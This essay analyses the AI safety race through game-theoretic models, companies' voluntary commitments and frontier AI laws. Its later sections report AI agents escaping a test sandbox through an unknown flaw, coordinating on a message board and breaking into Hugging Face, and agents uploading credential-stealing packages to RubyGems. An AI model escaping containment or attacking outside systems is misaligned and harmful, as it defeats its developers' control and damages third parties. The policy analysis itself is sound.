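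The lower-risk example shows why this can work. If a developer offers to sign but finds no partner, it hurries and gets 35, the same as the rival that refused. If both sign and keep their word, each gets 49. Offering to sign therefore doesn't lower a developer's payoff, apart from any expense of making the agreement, as long as the penalty for cheating is as large as the fine on haste would have been. Unlike the fine, the penalty can apply only to developers that have accepted it.

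In the simulations, most developers refused to sign an agreement when the risk of disaster was low and haste earned more. At moderate risks, the most common developers were those that signed, kept the agreement and punished signatories that broke it. At high risks, most developers were careful without any agreement. With a disaster risk of 60%, voluntary agreements led to less haste than penalties for all haste did, for most combinations of how much a penalty reduced the earnings of the punished developer and of the punisher. With a risk of 75%, care was dominant under both systems. The results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the other developer, punished those that broke the agreement.

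Penalties that harmed the punisher as much as the offender did not fully deter developers from signing the agreement and then rushing. This suggests that promises may fail if they can be broken without penalty, and AI companies' own safety promises may or may not turn out to be of that kind. The model is more convincing for two developers than for ten. If an agreement among ten takes effect only when all sign, one refusal can block it. If it takes effect without full membership, a developer that stays out can undercut the others, like the non-members in Barrett's model of treaties. Han and colleagues expected a race with more developers to give broadly similar results, but left agreements among many parties to later work.

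### Enforcement without a regulator

Customers might enforce safety themselves by refusing to use unsafe products. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can pay for accurate reporting about developers, follow free reporting that is no better than a coin toss, or ignore the media. Suppose that each user a developer gains is worth 0.4 to it, that safety costs it 0.1 per user it meets, and that accurate reporters are right 90% of the time. A safe developer is then 80 percentage points more likely than an unsafe one to win over a user who follows accurate reporting. Safety therefore pays if more than about 31% of users follow such reporting (0.1/(0.8 × 0.4)). If safety costs twice as much, the threshold rises to about 63%.

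Once good reporting has made most products safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Developers then neglect safety again, and reporting becomes worth paying for once more. Users also face a free-rider problem of their own, because those who read the reporting give developers a reason to be safe, which protects those who don't read it. Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt anything. Users and developers escaped that state in simulations where they occasionally tried something new at random. All the harm in this model falls on the user who chose the product, so the model can't show whether customers would stop a developer from endangering other people.

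Audits can also mislead users. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models two AI systems competing for users. One seeks approval, while the other, the audited system, checks each request for harm to the community and sometimes refuses. If users can recognize bad results and tell each other about them, the audited system can take over once enough people have adopted it. But then nobody switches back, even if the audit measures the wrong harms or misses those that appear only later. Lewis-Sandy concludes that widespread adoption of an audited system is not generally enough to protect the community.

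*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from a 2025 model by Tan in which developers may race even when they expect to lose money. Suppose that launching first costs 10 and brings 80% of a market worth 20, while the follower gets 20% at no cost. The system has a 10% chance of failing disastrously, which would destroy the market and cost each developer 100. The leader then expects to lose 5.6 and the follower 6.4. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither launched. Because a disaster would cost the follower as much as the leader, the risk gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

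Kapelko objects that most remedies for such a race require an authority with power over every developer, and no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would help developers share data and computing power, charge a fee that reflects the extra danger, and spend the money on making AI safer. Developers would pay the fee if it was cheaper than arranging the deal themselves. But the deals would speed up the race, and the scheme fails if the research they fund makes AI more capable rather than safer. This is a serious weakness because much safety research does some of both.

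### Which assumptions drive the results

Most of these models have a single large prize. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that AI might instead support many successful companies, just as open and proprietary AI models already coexist. Whether there is one prize or many could matter as much as the level of risk. If haste in the lower-risk example raised a developer's chance of winning to only 55%, instead of 80%, a hasty developer would get 44 against a careful rival, and the rival would get 36. Care would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no collective-action problem.

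Assumptions about detection are just as important. In Han and colleagues' models with punishment, developers notice haste within a round and the penalty slows the offender immediately. If an authority catches only one hasty developer in four, the fine has to be 76 instead of 19. Collecting the fine may be harder still. Suppose the authority can collect only from a developer that has won the race without a disaster. When both developers hurry, each has a 35% chance of winning this way, so the fine has to be at least 54 even if the authority catches everyone. If it catches half, the fine has to be about 109, which is more than the prize. An authority in this position would do better to inspect developers and stop unsafe work before the race ends.

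The simulated developers also learn by copying one another over many races. A real race may involve only a few developers and happen once, so the simulations are better at showing which incentives favor haste than at predicting how a particular company will act. Han and colleagues turned to theory in 2019 partly because there was little data on the race.

In these models, an institution that punishes developers costs nothing to run, never punishes the wrong one and has authority over everyone in the race. Lobbying can weaken a real rule considerably, as Europe's carbon dioxide limits show. Having authority over only some developers may be a bigger problem. In the lower-risk example, if only one of the two developers were certain to be fined 20 for hurrying, it would be careful but its rival would still hurry. The careful developer would get 16 and the rival 64. The risk of disaster would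 fall from 30% to 20%, compared with 2% if the fine covered both.

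## AI companies' voluntary safety promises, 2023 to 2026

In the models with signed agreements, a developer that signs and then hurries incurs a penalty. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable level, have signed several safety agreements since 2023, none of which included a penalty. The companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them and were easy for outsiders to see. They have a worse record on promises that could require them to give up computing power or fall behind competitors, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept those promises.

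### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
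- help people recognize AI-generated images and sound
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- study the risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House created no way to check whether the companies were complying.

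*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It divided the eight commitments into 30 items, such as whether a company had a program to detect disloyal employees, and gave a company one point for each item it had publicly shown it was meeting. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

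Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so these scores do not measure how many promises the companies kept. The companies had promised to publish something in only one of the eight commitments, and they got no points for work they did but did not publish. Even a perfect score would not show that the promises had changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same work without them.

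The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had together shown about eight of the 15 things they could have shown. The low average is much better evidence of secrecy than of poor security, because companies have a good reason to withhold security details that could help a thief, and some of the 11 hardly develop models at all.

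The wording also made breaches hard to identify. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so a company that trained no such model had little to do. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, suited to each kind of company, and a public report after six months on what each company had done.

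Some of the promised testing found problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government researchers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. In about half of their attempts, the researchers could take control of the computer systems the agent was using by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking it. OpenAI's own customers would have been the victims, so the company had a strong interest in fixing such flaws whatever its rivals did. American chemical companies had a similar interest in preventing explosions at their plants.

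OpenAI's pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety was far more expensive. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed that it had not kept the pledge. Chief executive Sam Altman reaffirmed the pledge in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was meeting the 20% figure because they could not see how it divided its computing power.

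### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a publicly checkable promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would state when risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below it. Four more companies signed later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American developers.

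By the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The others faced no penalty for not publishing one. Several of the 12 published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline helped.

Lily Stelling and colleagues later scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and no company got more than 35%. The promise not to deploy an intolerably dangerous model is hard to break, because each company decides for itself what is intolerable and whether a model has reached that point.

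### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with safeguards. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise did not depend on what other companies did.

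Anthropic met most of the detailed requirements at first. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

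In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the security requirements for that level to exclude theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, rather than from a few employees stealing the model. Both this change and the longer testing interval may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rule can bring the rule closer to what it is already doing.

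On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that no longer included the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change:

- **Tests had become ambiguous.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
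- **Governments had moved slowly.** American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- **The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company.** The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a collective-action problem as the reason for withdrawing the company's promise to pause. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause.

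The company kept some commitments that do not depend on what its rivals do. It promised to maintain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as its existing ones, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

### What Anthropic would do if its rivals were careful

An appendix to the new policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. Here, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

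| Scenario | Evidence about rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
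| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Only the commitment about competitors with strong safety measures is full conditional cooperation, in which Anthropic would hold back because the others were doing so. Anthropic promises restraint when it is in the lead because it would then lose little by holding back. This resembles the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, in which the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. "General upleveling" also depends on a competitor's conduct, but it requires little more than copying a good idea when the burden is reasonable.

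Conditional cooperation requires strong evidence about every competitor, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. If five competitors are close to the frontier and Anthropic is 90% sure that each is careful, independently of the others, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Rivals could supply that information by publishing their own risk reports and letting outsiders check them.

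None of the three scenarios covers the case that led Anthropic to change the policy, in which it is closely matched with a careless rival. Anthropic has since added that it may pause in other circumstances too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement obliges the company to pause.

Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable, and it has revised the definition since February. In the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. A model would not qualify if automation only kept progress from slowing down, even if it prevented a large slowdown.

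#### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

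The difference matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, and in that case OpenAI's clause is stricter. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has evidence that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic must delay because of its rivals only if it has evidence that all of them are careful. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards hold.

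Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer than either. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others, what evidence it would need, or how far it might weaken its safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people treated Anthropic's 2023 policy as a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with announcing the change in advance but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. On this view, the broken promises will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust any developer's commitments in future negotiations.

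Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the new policy inside the company, argued that such specific commitments had been a mistake from the beginning. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, but others have little reason to rely on a promise that a company may rewrite whenever it becomes too burdensome.

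The harm the change did to cooperation depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the lower-risk race between two developers, a rival does better by hurrying even if it believes the promise, so withdrawing the promise does little harm. In an assurance game, such as the higher-risk race, the promise could have been enough to make a rival careful too. Kaplan's remark implies that Anthropic thought its rivals would hurry anyway.

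*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research center GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

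Anthropic now also publishes safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and it has met at least some of them. By April 2026 it had started several ambitious security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters, almost three months early. Because the company set these goals and judged the results itself, the results are better evidence of effort than of safety.

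Anthropic can also point to its influence on others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and some governments, including the EU with its code of practice, later drew on the same ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes this influence partly to competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies then become more interested in those practices. This may work well for practices that a company would rather adopt than lose a good researcher, but it probably won't persuade a company to give up the lead.

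### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorized access, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents during testing.

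Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
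4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signed text contained no deadline. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it also had no penalties and did not specify who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might eventually make the measures law, but Trump was arguing for self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of his terms to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House therefore posed little threat of regulation.

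Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. If the controls slowed the signatories down, companies that had not signed could gain on them.

The wording of the third layer is also limited. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with modest controls could pass, just as a chemical company with modest goals could pass a Responsible Care audit. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not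 agree on a single testing method or a common auditor.

Two months later, on December 3, the companies met with members of Trump's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public will therefore be able to count in January how many companies have an auditor. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. These dates apply to all six companies, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

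#### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord but Microsoft had not, so neither agreement covers all the leading American developers.

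### Evaluators inside the companies

The most concrete change since the summer of 2026 is that some developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei proposed this in the fall and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other developers did. Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and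 chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

These terms took some negotiation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since information that shows how dangerous a model is may also help a rival build one.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements would support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI over safety the same week.

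The four evaluators have different terms. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside models during training, but it will also publish findings.

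Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which employees some of the evaluators speak to, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still extend access.

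Evaluators need time as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days at the company and so much material that they used AI agents for a large part of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the output of these agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who stay for months should do better, but they too will probably have more records than people can read.

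METR's presence at both companies could make conditional cooperation easier. An evaluator that both trust could tell each whether the other's safeguards were adequate without revealing how either built its models. Anthropic needs this kind of evidence to keep its promise to match careful competitors, but it would also need it about every other developer close to the frontier, including any in China.

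### Which promises companies kept

The table compares some of the promises that were specific enough to judge. The cost entries are rough because companies rarely publish what their safety measures cost.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul signatories, 2024) | Low | Anyone | 12 of 20 did by spring 2025 |
| Protect model weights (White House signatories, 2023) | High | Mostly insiders | Unknown |
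| Give 20% of computing to safety (OpenAI) | High | Insiders | Disputed |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | Possibly the lead in the race | Mostly Anthropic | Withdrawn before any pause |
| Give evaluators employee-level access (Anthropic, 2026) | Moderate | The evaluators | Largely kept |
| Give evaluators employee-level access (OpenAI, 2026) | Moderate | The evaluators | Partly kept |

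Whether a company kept a promise seems to have depended more on how burdensome the promise was than on how precise it was. OpenAI's promise of computing power was the only one that included a number, and a former employee said the company broke it. Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous, but the company says it introduced the required safeguards even when it was unsure that a model had crossed one, because it considered the burden reasonable. It withdrew its promise to pause when it expected that promise to become much more burdensome.

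The effect of outside checking is harder to separate from that of cost, because outsiders were least able to check the most expensive promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-level access, and their promises were roughly similar in cost, precision and ease of checking, yet Anthropic has kept its promise more fully. Something else must explain that difference, perhaps how much each company's leaders value outside review or how much each company stands to lose from bad publicity. Checking did make OpenAI's shortfall visible. Within a day of the company's announcement, critics were comparing the published terms with Altman's pledge, whereas nobody outside the company could check its promise of computing power in this way.

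Companies have sometimes made substantial sacrifices without having promised to. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November 2026 to improve its protections. A company can evidently restrain itself when its leaders think the danger justifies it. But because it can begin or end that restraint whenever it likes, rivals can't plan around it and have little assurance that they can safely slow down too.

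## Laws on frontier AI and how they are enforced

Anthropic ended its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but it could not end a legal duty that way. An authority that suspected a breach could demand documents and impose a fine. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that turn some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. These laws mostly require companies to write safety plans and disclose information, and they let the companies decide much of what goes into the plans.

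### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies, including American companies, that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI, and report serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission could not investigate or fine any of these companies.

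A Commission-approved code of practice describes how a company can meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories get a ready-made way to show that they comply. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow the code and that they can count on "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Meta has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission in some other way that it complies. It therefore gains much less by staying out than a chemical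 company gained by staying out of Responsible Care. The value of "increased trust" will become clearer when the Commission deals with a signatory that breaks the law.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

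In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool. A company can be fined for false answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

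The Commission's next steps may depend on politics as well as evidence. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

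### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, it covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The companies must publish a safety framework and reports on their models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

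A company can owe up to $1 million for each violation, including any breach of its own published framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law thus gives legal force to a document that companies had written voluntarily. The first dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Under the Seoul promises, such an accusation could only have embarrassed the company. But a company can reduce its risk of a violation by writing a less demanding framework.

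New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report the same kinds of incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours to report and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

The table compares the largest possible fines in Europe and California, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

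| Company's yearly revenue | Largest EU fine | Largest California fine per violation | California fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million | 1 million | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 300 million | 1 million | 0.01% |
| 100 billion | 3 billion | 1 million | 0.001% |

Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If breaking its framework let it release a model a week early, the fine would be trivial next to the extra sales, even if the state caught every breach. A company could commit several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. Even so, the maximum penalty is small compared with the roughly €159 million the EU charged Suzuki for missing a carbon dioxide target.

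### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and was running the models as agents, which act on their own, in a sandbox with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software from outside, and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for information about the test. About 1,200 agents had found a message board that other agents had set up, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

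Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of these harms had occurred. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

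KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all use the same definition. According to Mission Local, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

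Under this wording, a company has to report only if it judges that the danger has increased, but the state needs the report to make that judgment for itself. Even a reportable incident would have given the state little information. A report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the law does not authorize the office to demand a follow-up.

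The EU's definition also fits the case badly. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

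OpenAI nevertheless told the AI Office about the break-in. As a signatory of the code, it had agreed to report serious breaches involving its models, so the voluntary code may have achieved more than the wording of the law. But OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The act also may not cover models that a company uses only internally, and one such model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

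#### Who investigated

Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, invited by OpenAI, wrote the most detailed independent account. They could examine only the agents' activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI was negligent.

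A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, warning that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, bringing two claims under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with material already public. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times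 during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. At that rate, 80 violations would cost the two named defendants only $400,000 in total. The court might count far more violations, for example one for each customer that OpenAI misled. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost much more.

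The case may make other companies less willing to disclose their own failures, since much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own admissions. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet. A duty to disclose that covered every developer would reduce the advantage of silence. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests a legal safe harbor, like the one that protects people in aviation from punishment when they report an incident. That would make reporting safer for companies, but overly broad protection would weaken their incentive to prevent incidents.

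### The federal government

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (*Newsom Orders AI Oversight*, Random Lengths News, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for dangerous models. In 2024, eight California members of Congress opposed a stricter state bill. One of them, Ro Khanna, still thinks Congress should regulate AI instead of the states, but Congress has not passed a federal equivalent of that bill since.

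Federal politicians have also tried to override state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but dropped the plan in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could still override SB 53, which would leave companies with fewer duties unless Congress also created federal ones.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for federal law that goes well beyond disclosure. He compares advanced models to airplanes, which need technical testing before anyone may use them. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent testers would check every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks in those areas.

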